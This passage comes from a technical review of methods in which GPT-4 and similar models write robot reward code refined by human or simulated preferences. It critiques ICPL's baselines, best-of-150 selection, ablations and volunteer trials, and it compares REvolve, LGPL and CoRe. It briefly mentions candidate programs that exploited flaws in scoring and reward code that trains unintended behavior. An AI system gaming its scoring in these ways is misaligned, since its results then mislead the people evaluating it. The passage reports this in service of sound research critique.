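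Yu and colleagues also left out one of SURF's two main parts, the cropping of clips, because a trajectory's length can affect whether it is better than another. They kept only the pseudo-labels.

All the methods used the training settings that come with Isaac Gym. *ORSO* (2024) notes that the PPO settings work well with the human-written rewards. These settings may suit a learned reward less well, because it keeps changing while the agent trains. ICPL's rewards also differ from the human-written ones, but each stays fixed while its policy trains.

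On the running tasks, PEBBLE did about as well as the dense reward used by its judge allows. Agents trained directly on that reward scored 10.35 on Ant and 6.93 on Humanoid in the 2024 paper, and 6.75 and 5.89 in *RF-Agent*. PEBBLE's best scores, 9.36 and 6.16, fall between these. Even a perfect copy of the dense reward would include its terms for posture and effort, while ICPL's judge used only speed, which is what the methods were scored on.

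This mismatch doesn't fully explain the results. When PrefPPO's judge also used the sparse score, the result with 15,000 queries rose from 1.32 to 1.87 on Humanoid but fell from 4.63 to 3.69 on Ant. However, PrefPPO is the weakest of the three on these tasks, and the same change might have helped PEBBLE more.

### What GPT-4 could do without feedback

The baselines also had less information about the task. On ShadowHand, a reward model starts with 211 unlabelled observations and 20 action values, while GPT-4 gets a one-sentence description of the task and variables with names such as `object_rot` and `goal_rot`.

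For the humanoid, the code contains everything GPT-4 needs to write a reward close to the score. Ma and colleagues show that it includes two variables, `potentials` and `prev_potentials`, which hold the negative distance to a far-off target, divided by the length of a time step, for the current and previous steps. Subtracting the previous value from the current one gives the humanoid's speed towards the target.

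ICPL can reasonably use this information, since a person who wants a robot to do something can usually describe the task in a sentence. But the comparison then combines the value of the description with the value of the feedback. Open-loop sampling separates the two by having GPT-4 write 30 reward functions from the initial prompt, as many as in a full ICPL run, without feedback on any of them.

| Task | Best baseline at any budget | Open-loop sampling | ICPL | Share of the gap closed without feedback |
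|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 9.36 | 9.35 | 12.04 | None |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 70% |
| ShadowHand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 71% |
| AllegroHand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 95% |
| Quadcopter | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 90% |

On the cabinet task, open-loop sampling did exactly as well as ICPL. It closed nearly all of the gap with the robot dog too.

Ant is the one task where open-loop sampling only matched the best baseline, which makes it possible to compare how many queries the methods need for the same score. A person can find the best of 30 videos with 29 comparisons. PEBBLE needed 1,500 queries to match that score and reached only 7.26 with 150, so open-loop sampling needed between 5 and 52 times fewer. None of this reduction comes from GPT-4 learning what the judge prefers, because the 29 comparisons only select the final policy, which takes less than 5 bits of information.

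Yu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 had not simply memorised good rewards for these tasks, because open-loop sampling would then have done as well as ICPL. That argument applies only to the improvement from feedback, so memory could still explain much of the open-loop result. Ma and colleagues have more direct evidence against copying. They calculated Eureka's rewards and the human-written ones on the same recorded steps and found mostly weak correlations, some negative, whereas a slightly altered copy of the human-written code would have correlated strongly. The correlations were weaker on harder tasks.

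Compared with open-loop sampling, feedback raised the score by 40% on ShadowHand, 29% on Ant, 11% on Humanoid and 5% on AllegroHand. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 27% over five tasks. But this includes a 52% gain on Quadcopter, which amounts to hovering about 2 centimetres closer to the target. Without Quadcopter, the average is 21%.

Researchers who use language models to search for other kinds of programs have also found that independent sampling is hard to beat. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares two simple sampling methods with purpose-built search systems in four domains. At least one simple method matched or beat the purpose-built system in every setting. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that comparisons based on the number of candidate programs gave evolutionary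 search about six times as many tokens as independent sampling. When token budgets were equal and programs that exploited flaws in the scoring were excluded, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 cases.

ICPL's prompts are also longer than open-loop prompts, so it uses more tokens for the same 30 programs. The extra tokens matter less for reward design, because each program also requires a full training run, which probably takes far more compute than writing the program. The number of policies trained is therefore a reasonable measure of compute, and it is the same for both methods.

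The search method also appears to matter for reward code. In *RF-Agent*, a tree search that can return to earlier programs scored 14.09 on ShadowHand and 7.10 on Ant, while Eureka scored 12.27 and 5.77 with the same language model and limit of 80 reward functions.

### The best of 150 policies

Yu and colleagues measure each policy at regular intervals during training and keep its highest score. ICPL trains six policies in each of five rounds per run, and its final score is the best from five runs, or 150 policies. Each baseline trains one policy per run, so its final score is the best of only five.

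If policies were random draws from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of five about 1.2. On Ant, PEBBLE's runs with 1,500 queries had a standard deviation of 0.71, so another 145 attempts might have added about one point, which is less than ICPL's lead of 2.7 points. On ShadowHand, PEBBLE's runs with 15,000 queries differed so little that no realistic number of attempts would have brought PEBBLE near ICPL's score.

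All these selections use the ground-truth score, so someone who uses ICPL because they have no such score can't find the best of 150 policies this way. In the 2026 version of the paper, Yu and colleagues reply that the metric is meant to show the strongest candidate rather than an average run. They add that ICPL's mean score is consistently better than the baselines', and they put more weight on the improvement from round to round. On Ant and ShadowHand, the best score in a round tended to be higher in later rounds. Every round trains six new policies, so taking the maximum wouldn't produce this rise by itself. However, Yu and colleagues chose these two tasks because ICPL gained most over open-loop sampling on them.

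Ma and colleagues handle luck differently in their own evaluation of Eureka. They train five new policies on the final reward function and report the average, as does *RF-Agent*. Someone who only needs one good policy can keep the lucky one, but averaging gives a better idea of whether the reward function itself is good.

Eureka's scores may depend heavily on whether a study reports maxima or means. With six reward functions in each of five rounds, Eureka scored 9.06 on Humanoid and 25.25 on AllegroHand in Yu and colleagues' study, which reports maxima. It scored 7.24 and 14.60 in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, which reports means. The second study also used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

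Open-loop sampling also gets 150 attempts, so its comparison with ICPL is fairer. The published maxima and standard deviations also limit what the averages could have been, because the highest of any five numbers is between about 0.45 and 2 standard deviations above their mean. On Ant, ICPL's five runs must have averaged at least 8.7, and the open-loop runs at most 8.3. On ShadowHand, ICPL averaged at least 9.5 and open-loop sampling at most 8.4. ICPL therefore did better on average on both tasks. On Humanoid, AllegroHand and Quadcopter, the possible ranges overlap, so either method could have averaged higher.

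### Which parts of the feedback help?

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of ICPL's feedback to see what each part contributes. The table shows the highest score of five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. In every version with feedback, the feedback showed GPT-4 how the components of the current programs changed during training. "History" means the traces from earlier winners.

| Feedback to GPT-4 | Ant | Humanoid | ShadowHand | AllegroHand |
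|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (open-loop) | 9.35 (2.34) | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.48 (2.44) | 23.88 (7.91) |
| Best program | 11.97 (0.71) | 8.21 (2.88) | 13.66 (1.83) | 25.39 (3.42) |
| Best and worst programs | 10.53 (0.39) | 9.42 (2.10) | 11.63 (1.25) | 23.74 (8.80) |
| Best, worst and descriptions of changes | 10.50 (0.45) | 8.34 (0.60) | 10.77 (2.30) | 25.64 (9.46) |
| Full ICPL, with the history | 12.04 (1.69) | 9.23 (0.93) | 13.23 (1.88) | 25.03 (3.72) |

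Yu and colleagues take the low scores in the fourth row as evidence that the history matters. But the second row has no history either, and its scores are close to those of full ICPL or better on every task except Humanoid. Not every part of the feedback seems to help. Adding the worst program appears to lower the scores on three of the four tasks, and adding the history appears to reverse the drop on two of them. With only five runs and standard deviations this large, the differences between the versions with feedback may well be due to chance.

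Open-loop sampling is not always the worst, contrary to what Yu and colleagues say. It came last on Ant, ShadowHand and Quadcopter, but on each of the other four harder tasks at least one version with feedback did worse. On the cabinet task, for example, the version that saw only the best program scored 0.51, while open-loop sampling scored 1.00.

The first two rows allow an unusually clean comparison between generating rewards with and without feedback. Without the choice of worst videos, ICPL needs 29 comparisons instead of 49, the same number needed to find the best of 30 open-loop videos. Both versions train 30 policies, but only ICPL passes the choices on to GPT-4 along the way. On Ant and ShadowHand, the version with feedback averaged at least 10.5 and 10.0, well above the highest possible open-loop averages of 8.3 and 8.4. This is probably the best evidence in the study that GPT-4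 can make use of preferences. It also suggests that the 20 extra comparisons ICPL uses to find the worst videos and rank them below the rest may not be worth making.

### Training time

A full ICPL run on Humanoid took 16.4 hours. PEBBLE took 16.6 hours with 1,500 queries, SURF took 12.5 and PrefPPO took 2.2. ICPL can train 30 policies in about the time PEBBLE trains one because PEBBLE uses a different learning algorithm, which was much slower here. PrefPPO was faster than ICPL because it also uses PPO but trains only one policy.

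How much human time ICPL saves depends on the query budget it is compared with. At three to five seconds per answer, 1,500 queries take 75 to 125 minutes, and 15,000 take 12 to 21 hours. A person who spent a minute on each of ICPL's 30 videos would need half an hour. Compared with 1,500 queries, ICPL would then save roughly an hour, and its scores were also much higher.

### What it means to match Eureka

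ICPL scored higher than Eureka on Ant, Humanoid and ShadowHand, and slightly lower on AllegroHand, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Yu and colleagues call Eureka an approximate upper bound for ICPL because Eureka has direct access to the score. They also believe that switching Eureka to six working functions per round helped it on harder tasks, where many of its original 16 functions didn't run. However, 16 functions per round would have given it up to 80 candidates per run instead of 30.

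The two methods work similarly in this experiment. In each round, both pick the winning program by the same score and show it to GPT-4. The main difference is that Eureka also gives GPT-4 the numbers, while ICPL gives it the worst program and a history of earlier winners. The similar results suggest that GPT-4 can do about as well without the scores, as long as it is told which program scored highest.

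Both methods also leave much room for improvement. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* describes a method that starts each new policy from a mixture of the previous round's best policy and random weights, instead of from scratch. It scored 24.34 on ShadowHand, compared with 9.56 for Eureka in the same study, and used 11% less training experience. Continuing to train a good policy raised the score much more than feedback did in ICPL.

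The simulated judge compares exact speeds, but a person has to estimate them from videos in which the robots may be running in different directions. Matching Eureka therefore doesn't show that a person's choices can replace a score.

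## Does the method work when real people do the ranking?

ICPL can work when people choose the videos, though the evidence that their choices improve the result is weaker than the evidence for simulated preferences. Yu and colleagues ran trials with seven volunteers. On two of the five tasks that have a score, agents from these trials clearly did better on average than agents from open-loop sampling. In another trial, a volunteer used ICPL to get a humanoid to jump with both legs, a goal for which nobody has a good score.

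### Who took part, and in what

The researchers recruited student volunteers aged 19 to 30 through posters on campus. None had worked with the tasks before. Five worked on tasks from Isaac Gym and two on the jumping task. They followed the usual ICPL procedure, picking the best and worst of six videos in each round.

Yu and colleagues left out four of the nine Isaac Gym tasks. The language model could already do three of them without feedback (balancing a pole, balancing a ball and opening a cabinet), so volunteers had nothing to improve. In the fourth, a robot dog has to follow randomly chosen commands for speed and turning, and people could hardly tell from a video whether it was obeying. The trials therefore cover only tasks that people can judge by eye, at least roughly.

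For the two running robots, volunteers compared how long each one took to cover the same distance and also looked at its posture. Posture isn't part of the score, but considering it may help, as it did with the four-legged robot of Christiano and colleagues. For the quadcopter, volunteers checked whether it flew quickly to its position and settled there. For the robot hands, the target orientation appears next to the hand and changes after each success, so a viewer can simply watch how often it changes.

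The table shows the highest score from five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Task | Open-loop sampling | ICPL, simulated preferences | ICPL, volunteers | Volunteers' gain over open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 (0.32) | −0.0195 (0.09) | −0.0183 (0.29) | 55.4% |
| Ant | 9.35 (2.35) | 12.04 (1.69) | 11.14 (0.37) | 19.2% |
| Humanoid | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.39 (0.53) | 1.0% |
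| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) | 13.3% |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 24.13 (6.52) | 1.1% |

The volunteers' results come from a slightly stricter test. With simulated preferences, the policy chosen from each run is the one with the best ground-truth score. In the human trials, the volunteer chooses the policy, and the score only determines which of the five runs is reported. It isn't clear whether each volunteer repeated one task five times or did each of the five tasks once. If each repeated one task, every result in the volunteers' column depends on a single person's judgement.

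### Most of the average gain comes from one task

Yu and colleagues report that ICPL with volunteers improved on open-loop sampling by 18.4% on average, though the five gains in their table average 18.0%. More than half of that comes from Quadcopter, where the best quadcopter hovered 1.8 centimetres from its target with ICPL and 4.1 with open-loop sampling. The size of that gain depends on how the task is scored. If the score were one metre minus the distance, the same flights would show a gain of 2.4%. The other four tasks average about 9%, and the gain is close to 1% on Humanoid and AllegroHand. The researchers count ICPL as better on only three of the five tasks, presumably because they treat those two as ties.

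On Quadcopter, the best flight is a poor guide to what a volunteer should expect from one run. The standard deviations of 29 and 32 centimetres are more than ten times the gain of 2.3 centimetres. The best of five runs is always at least 0.45 standard deviations better than their average, so the volunteers' average run must have ended about 15 centimetres or more from the target.

The same reasoning makes the results on Ant and ShadowHand look better. The volunteers' runs must have averaged at least 10.4 on Ant and 8.9 on ShadowHand, while the open-loop runs averaged at most 8.3 and 8.4. On Humanoid, the best runs differed by only 1%, but a typical run was probably better with volunteers, because the average was between 7.3 and 8.2 with them and between 5.0 and 7.6 without feedback. On AllegroHand, the possible ranges for the two averages overlap almost completely.

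However, the volunteers worked with GPT-4o, while the open-loop scores come from the earlier experiment with GPT-4. The gain on Ant and ShadowHand could therefore overstate or understate how much the volunteers' choices helped, depending on whether GPT-4o writes better or worse reward code for these tasks than GPT-4. Open-loop sampling with GPT-4o would have separated the effect of the volunteers from the effect of the model.

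The change of model also complicates the comparison between people and the simulated judge. If we ignore that change, the volunteers achieved about two thirds of the simulated judge's gain on Ant and a third of it on ShadowHand. On Quadcopter they did better than the simulated judge, but only by about a millimetre, which is too small a difference to see in a video.

### Choosing the slower runner

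Yu and colleagues describe one Humanoid run in detail. In the first round, the six humanoids had these scores, which the volunteer couldn't see:

| Video | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.593 | 2.744 | 4.520 | 0.192 | 2.517 | 5.937 |

The volunteer first ruled out videos 0 and 3, in which the humanoid mostly spun around. The volunteer then compared how quickly the humanoid ran out of view in the other videos, and correctly judged it to be slower in 1 and 4. In the remaining two videos, 2 and 5, the humanoid ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer chose 2, although 5 scored 31% higher.

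The volunteer may have been less wrong than this suggests. The score counts only progress towards a distant target, so a humanoid that runs at an angle moves faster than its score indicates. But a humanoid running at 5.937 would have to be about 40 degrees off course to score 4.520, and Yu and colleagues call the differences in direction minor. Also, the videos show the agent at the end of training, while the score is the highest of ten measurements taken during training, so the two may not match exactly.

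GPT-4o then built on the slower humanoid's program. The volunteer's favourites in the next four rounds scored 6.069, 6.814, 6.363 and 6.983, so the second-round favourite was already faster than the humanoid the volunteer had passed over. In round four the volunteer mistakenly chose the second-fastest humanoid over one that scored 6.813, but the next round's favourite was faster than both. The run still finished well below the 8.39 of the best volunteer run on this task. Nobody reran it with the correct choices, so it is unknown how much the mistakes affected the final score.

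Judging by the code, the first mistake probably did so little damage because the chosen program already rewarded speed and an upright torso, which were the right things to reward. Later versions kept both terms and changed their temperatures. In round one, standing upright instead of lying flat was worth half as much as speeding up from a standstill to 1 metre per second. By round five it was worth about a quarter more than that increase in speed, which may have helped the humanoid learn to stay on its feet before it ran. Three other terms were supposed to penalise force, extreme joint angles and large actions, but a sign error in all five rounds made them reward these instead. The error did no visible harm, because the three terms together could change the reward by at most 0.06 points per step, while running at 5 metres per second earned more than 90.

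ICPL also tolerates some errors of judgement. A volunteer who confuses the two fastest humanoids still gives GPT-4o a good program to work from. Choosing a spinning humanoid would be a much worse mistake, but it is easy to avoid. Yu and colleagues report that volunteers could reliably filter out very poor results, and that their choices were usually close to those of the simulated judge.

### Disagreement with the score isn't always a mistake

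When the task is to run as fast as possible, a person who chooses a slower runner has made an error. But a person who disagrees with the score may be right if the score describes the task poorly.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) measured this disagreement for drone acrobatics. A person compared 1,000 pairs of flights and called 76 of them ties. On the other 924, the person agreed with a hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. The paper attributes the low agreement to the reward capturing little of what an observer values in a manoeuvre, rather than to careless answers. A policy trained on the person's choices flew the intended loop in simulation and on a real drone.

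In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants sorted trajectories into rating classes. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar ground-truth returns, which a simulated rater doesn't do. Some of this may be inconsistency, but some probably reflects qualities the return doesn't measure. Some participants also put only one trajectory into certain classes, so a method tuned on evenly spread simulated ratings may have trouble with real ones.

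A simulated judge can't test whether ICPL picks up such wishes, because it ranks by score alone. The jumping task is therefore important, even though its results are harder to measure.

### Teaching a humanoid to jump

The task description was "to make humanoid jump like a real human". Most of the agents learned what Yu and colleagues call a leg-lift jump, in which the humanoid pushes off with one leg and then lowers its raised leg to stay in the air longer. This meets the literal goal of getting off the ground, but the reward programs that produced it improved little in later rounds and never led to a human-like jump.

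In round one of the trial the paper describes, the volunteer chose the two-legged attempt, in which the humanoid never left the floor, over the leg-lift jump. The trial ran for six rounds instead of the usual five, or 59 comparisons as the paper counts them. By the last two rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before taking off.

The reward code changed much less than the behaviour. All six published programs have the same four terms, which reward upward movement of the torso, little horizontal movement, low contact forces and leg joints close to their neutral position. GPT-4o mostly adjusted the temperatures. For example, if the torso rises 3 centimetres in one step, the upward-movement term is worth 1.35 points in round one and 2.7 in round six. GPT-4o changed a formula only once, in round five, when it rewrote the joint term so that joints bent in opposite directions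 no longer cancelled each other out.

None of the programs compares the left leg with the right, although the simulator's code provides a separate contact force for each. The code therefore never explicitly called for the two-legged jump the volunteer wanted. The adjusted terms may happen to favour that jump, or one training run may have found it by chance. Training several new policies on the final program would help show which explanation is right.

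### What a vote of 17 to 3 can show

Because there was no score for jumping, Yu and colleagues asked 20 other volunteers to compare a video from ICPL with one from open-loop sampling, shown in random order. Seventeen preferred the ICPL video. The open-loop video was a reasonably strong baseline, because a volunteer had picked it as the best of 180. GPT-4o had written the programs for those videos in five separate runs of 36.

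If all 20 voters had chosen at random, ICPL's video would have received 17 or more votes only about once in 800 tries, so people clearly preferred it. But everyone voted on the same pair of videos, so the experiment compares the two methods only once, however many people vote.

If both methods were equally good and each produced a natural jump half the time, only ICPL would produce one in a quarter of comparisons. The vote in those comparisons could easily be just as lopsided. To estimate how often ICPL wins, the researchers would have needed votes on many pairs of videos, with each pair coming from new, independent runs of both methods. They don't give a success rate for the jumping trials, which involved only two volunteers.

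### Two to three days per run

Each run with a volunteer took two to three days, compared with 16.4 hours for a simulated Humanoid run. Six new policies trained for several hours between rounds, and the next round couldn't start until the volunteer had answered. Much of the extra time was probably spent waiting for the volunteer, for instance when training finished in the middle of the night.

In RLHF, the person always has new clips to judge. ICPL needs little of a volunteer's attention, but five runs in a row would take 10 to 15 days.

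To shorten the wait, Yu and colleagues propose training an agent continuously while the reward function changes, so that it doesn't have to relearn how to stand and walk in every round. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* already does something similar, using a score instead of a person. But with human judges, this would make the videos harder to interpret. A humanoid that learned the leg-lift jump under an old reward function might keep doing it under a new one, and the volunteer would then wrongly attribute the jump to the new function.

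Yu and colleagues also suggest letting participants explain their choices in writing. Each round would take as long as before, but a run might need fewer rounds. For example, a volunteer could write "use both legs" after the first round instead of waiting for an agent that happened to try it.

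## How else have language-model proposals been combined with human rankings?

ICPL keeps one program per round, and the person has to wait while new policies train. REvolve keeps many reward programs at once and collects comments along with votes. Language-Guided Preference Learning (LGPL) trains no new policies after the person answers, so the robot's behaviour changes right away. CoRe combines reward code with a learned reward model and gets its comparisons from an AI model. None of these last three papers tests its method against ICPL or the other two methods.

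### A population of reward programs

Eureka and ICPL both build each round on a single winner. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, argue that such a greedy search can settle too early on a mediocre design and wastes the programs it discards. Their method borrows from biological evolution. It divides the reward programs among 13 groups, called islands, and runs for seven generations:

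1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. In the first generation, it has only the task description and the list of variables. Later, it either mutates an existing program by changing one component or crosses two programs by combining their best components. Each option has a 50% chance, and programs with higher ratings are more likely to become parents.
2. The system trains a policy on each program.
3. People watch pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better one or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what was good and what needs improvement.
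4. The votes update the programs' ratings. A new program stays if its rating is at least the average on its island.

Programs also move between islands occasionally. A new program only has to match its own island's average, so one with a useful term for balance can survive even if its humanoid runs slowly. But with 16 programs spread at random over 13 islands, most islands start with one program or none, which leaves few pairs to cross at first.

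GPT-4 uses the ticked boxes to decide what to change. In one example, evaluators approved of how a simulated car avoided collisions and kept to its lane, but not of its steering. The existing reward for smooth steering was $e^{-Ts/0.1}$, where $s$ measures how much the last four steering actions varied and $T$ is the temperature. GPT-4 squared $s/0.1$, which gives $e^{-T(s/0.1)^2}$. If $T$ is 1, a small correction with $s = 0.05$ earns 0.78 points instead of 0.61, while a swerve with $s = 0.2$ earns 0.02 instead of 0.14.

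### What a lead in Elo points means

REvolve turns votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess. Every program starts with 1,500 points. If programs A and B have $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ points, A's expected result against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

After a vote, A's rating changes by $32(f - E_A)$, where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie. If two programs have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A program rated 1,600 that loses to one rated 1,500 drops about 20 points, because that result was less expected.

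This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where 174 points correspond to a difference of 1 in Bradley-Terry score. But the ratings describe finished policies. Unlike RLHF, REvolve never fits the reward itself to the votes.

Hazra and colleagues used three tasks: driving a car through a simulated neighbourhood for 1,000 steps without crashing, making a humanoid run for 1,000 steps without falling, and opening a door with a robot hand within 400 steps. A new group of evaluators then compared the best policies from each method. In the "Auto" versions, a hand-written score and the reward traces replaced the human feedback.

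| | Driving | Humanoid | Door opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

On the humanoid task, REvolve leads the version of Eureka that uses human feedback by 29 points, so people should prefer REvolve's humanoid about 54% of the time. Its leads of 76 points in driving and 72 in door opening correspond to 61% and 60%. People should prefer REvolve's results to those of the expert-written rewards about 74% of the time on every task.

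The true differences could be larger. All policies start with the same rating, and one vote moves a rating by less than 32 points, so a large gap takes many votes to develop. A policy that beats another in all three of their comparisons leads by only about 87 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 62%.

The car scores within 11 points of the expert human driver, so evaluators would choose each almost equally often. But the evaluators saw only short clips from a familiar neighbourhood. When Hazra and colleagues used the same reward to train a new car in heavier traffic, it lasted 135 of 1,000 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Cars trained on Eureka's reward and the expert's reward lasted only 99 and 71 steps. The researchers suspect the problem was the car's vision, which sometimes missed oncoming traffic, so the reward may not be the cause.

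### 1,400 votes, but no test against RLHF

In each generation, ten evaluators judged 20 pairs of videos each, for a total of 1,400 judgements over seven generations. Watching all the pairs takes 12 to 16 hours, even if the two videos in each pair play side by side. ICPL's volunteers could watch all 30 of their videos in about half an hour.

The search also takes much more computation. One generation took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for driving and 24 hours for each of the other tasks. A full search therefore needed about two weeks for driving (roughly 5,600 processor-hours) and one week for each of the others (roughly 2,700), so Hazra and colleagues ran only two searches per task.

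In an appendix, REvolve estimates that RLHF would need far more human data than its own method, but the paper doesn't include an RLHF run. It argues that a reward model that takes videos as input must be a large neural network, and cites a video classifier trained on 650,000 clips. That classifier learned to name the action in a clip, which is a different problem from predicting which of two clips a person prefers. Reward models for simulated robots usually don't need video either, because they can take joint positions and speeds as input. With such inputs, PEBBLE and the method of Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots to walk and run with 1,400 human answers or fewer.

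So there is no evidence that REvolve needs fewer answers than RLHF, at least for the humanoid. The estimate is more plausible for the car, which steers using camera images, but nobody has measured how many comparisons RLHF would need to train it.

### Is it the population or the people?

Human feedback seems to have helped REvolve even on scores that don't depend on human opinion. The best program from the version with human feedback made the humanoid run at an average of 5.67 metres per second, against 4.71 for the automatic version. In door opening, the version with human feedback scored 0.81 and the automatic version scored 0.64. If every attempt succeeded, the hand took about 180 steps to open the door with human feedback and about 300 without it.

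This is surprising, because the automatic version chose its programs by these same scores. Hazra and colleagues suggest that a speed or a step count gives GPT-4 much less information than detailed comments do. That would make the comments more important than the votes, but the experiment can't separate their effects, since people supplied both. With two searches per task, part of the difference could also be luck.

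The evidence that the population helps is weaker. In the original experiments, REvolve Auto beat Eureka Auto on all three tasks. *RF-Agent* later compared the two automatic methods on seven Isaac Gym tasks, with 80 reward programs each, and found similar average scores. On a scale where 0 is the result of training on the sparse score and 1 is the result of training on the expert's reward, REvolve averaged 0.67 and Eureka 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini. With the stronger GPT-4o, they averaged 2.03 and 2.00. REvolve did clearly worse on the ShadowHand task with GPT-4o, scoring 9.02 to Eureka's 12.27.

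Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, tested both versions of REvolve in another driving simulator. The cars reached their destination without a collision in 83% of episodes with the standard version and 63% with the automatic one. The figure was 73% for the best expert-written reward and 97% for DriveMind, which scores camera-based images against written descriptions of good and bad driving. The 83% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 24 points, which is what two perfect runs and one at 50% would produce. Wasif and colleagues also describe the standard version only as a code search by a language model and don't mention voters, so the gap between 83% and 63% may not reflect human feedback.

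### Five numbers instead of a program

LGPL gives the language model a much smaller job. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, wanted people to be able to adjust how a small four-legged robot walks, for example to make it look happy or scared. Engineers had already written the terms of the reward, and GPT-4 fills in five numbers: a target speed, a target pitch (how far the body tilts up or down), and one number each for trotting, pacing and bounding. The robot uses whichever gait has the highest number. The reward is

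$$r = w_1 m_1(x_1) + w_2 m_2(x_2) + \dots + w_5 m_5(x_5)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_5$ are the five settings, each $m$ measures how well the robot's current movement matches its setting, and each $w$ is a fixed weight.

The user describes a behaviour in words. GPT-4 proposes four different candidates, using expert-written examples that each pair a description with its settings. For "happy", it might suggest trotting and bounding at several speeds and pitches. The user watches the robot try each candidate and ranks all four. LGPL then looks for the settings that make this ranking most probable under the Bradley-Terry model.

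Because the last step is a statistical fit, the result can be better than any of the candidates. Suppose four gaits differ only in pitch, at 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees, and the user prefers 6. Ranking them by closeness to 6 gives the order 5, 10, 0, 15. Only a target between 5 and 7.5 degrees produces that order, so the fit can produce a pitch that the user has never seen. In ICPL, such an improvement has to come from the language model's next attempt.

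A ranking of four trajectories carries at most 4.6 bits. To get more training data from it, LGPL cuts each trajectory into overlapping segments and assumes that the user's order holds for every pair of segments, much as SURF does when it crops clips. With 200-step trajectories and 50-step segments, one ranking would yield 135,000 comparisons, but they would contain no new information about the user. LGPL can work with so little information because it has only five numbers to learn and GPT-4 has already narrowed the search.

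### One policy for every setting

LGPL can try a new reward without retraining because Clark and colleagues trained a single policy for all settings in advance. The policy takes the five numbers as input, along with the robot's joint positions and speeds. During training, the system drew the numbers at random and rewarded the policy for matching them, so the policy learned gaits such as a slow trot with the nose down and a fast bound with the nose up. When a user's ranking produces new settings, the system enters them and the robot changes its gait.

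This shifts work to the engineers, who have to decide beforehand what users might want to change. If a user wants the robot to hop on two legs, no combination of these five numbers will reward that. Adding settings would let users ask for more behaviors, but Clark and colleagues expect that GPT-4's proposals and the fit would both get worse for the same number of answers. The reward also has to be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with each setting, because the fit relies on this to find better settings. ICPL and REvolve require neither settings chosen beforehand nor a differentiable reward.

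### How close LGPL gets

The researchers first tested LGPL in simulation on five behaviours: happy, sad, scared, angry and excited. An expert chose the correct settings for each, and a program ranked the candidates by their reward under those settings. The average squared error in the learned settings was 0.223 for LGPL, 0.455 for preference learning with random candidates, and 0.821 for GPT-4 without any ranking. The paper reports that LGPL's error was 53% and 62% lower than the other two, but these numbers give 51% and 73%.

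With only four ranked trajectories, preference learning alone often did worse than GPT-4 alone, because four random gaits rarely include one that resembles the goal. When the ranking of GPT-4's candidates came from GPT-4 itself instead of the expert's settings, results improved only sometimes. So both the proposals and the outside ranking seem to matter.

In the first user study, 11 people watched videos of these five behaviours. They preferred LGPL's version about 76% of the time and rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average for matching the description, while the other methods averaged between 3.9 and 4.4. The participants only judged finished gaits, so their ratings didn't help produce them.

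The second study tested the whole process with five people. Each described two behaviours of their own choosing, such as "playful" or "nervous", and ranked four candidates for each. Participants preferred LGPL to the alternatives in about 77% of comparisons, or 23 of 30. It again averaged 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for preference learning alone and 3.9 for GPT-4 alone. The study took about 20 minutes.

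Participants could also give GPT-4 written corrections after seeing its first attempt, but this raised its average only from 3.9 to 4.2, well within the margin of error. Written comments had worked much better for Eureka's humanoid, where the person could point to a low torso or a missing penalty. Describing what would make a walk look more playful is harder than pointing out such faults, and much harder than picking the more playful of two walks.

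### Reward code with a network to fill the gaps

CoRe, a 2026 system by Ni and colleagues, is based on the idea that some of what people want is easy to write down and the rest has to be learned from examples. A language model writes the first part as reward code, and a neural network learns the rest from images. The system limits each part to between −0.5 and 0.5 points per step, so that neither dominates, and then adds the two.

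Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, compares pairs of videos. CoRe uses Gemini's answers both to train the neural network and to choose which code to use. In each of five searches, the language model writes four candidates, and CoRe keeps the one that agrees with the largest share of the stored answers. This takes almost no time because CoRe doesn't have to train a policy on every candidate.

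Ni and colleagues chose this test because the reward code with the best task score can train the wrong behavior. When a robot arm has to hammer in a nail, for example, the code that gets the nail in furthest may train the arm to strike with the handle, which a judge watching the video can object to.

On seven robot-arm tasks, CoRe succeeded 99% of the time on average, as often as with the human-written dense reward. Eureka reached 76% and RL-VLM-F 57%. The separate parts did much worse than the combination:

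| Reward | Average success on seven tasks | Success at pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the code | 53% | 17% |
| Code after four revisions | 83% | 59% |
| Neural network alone | 59% | 9% |
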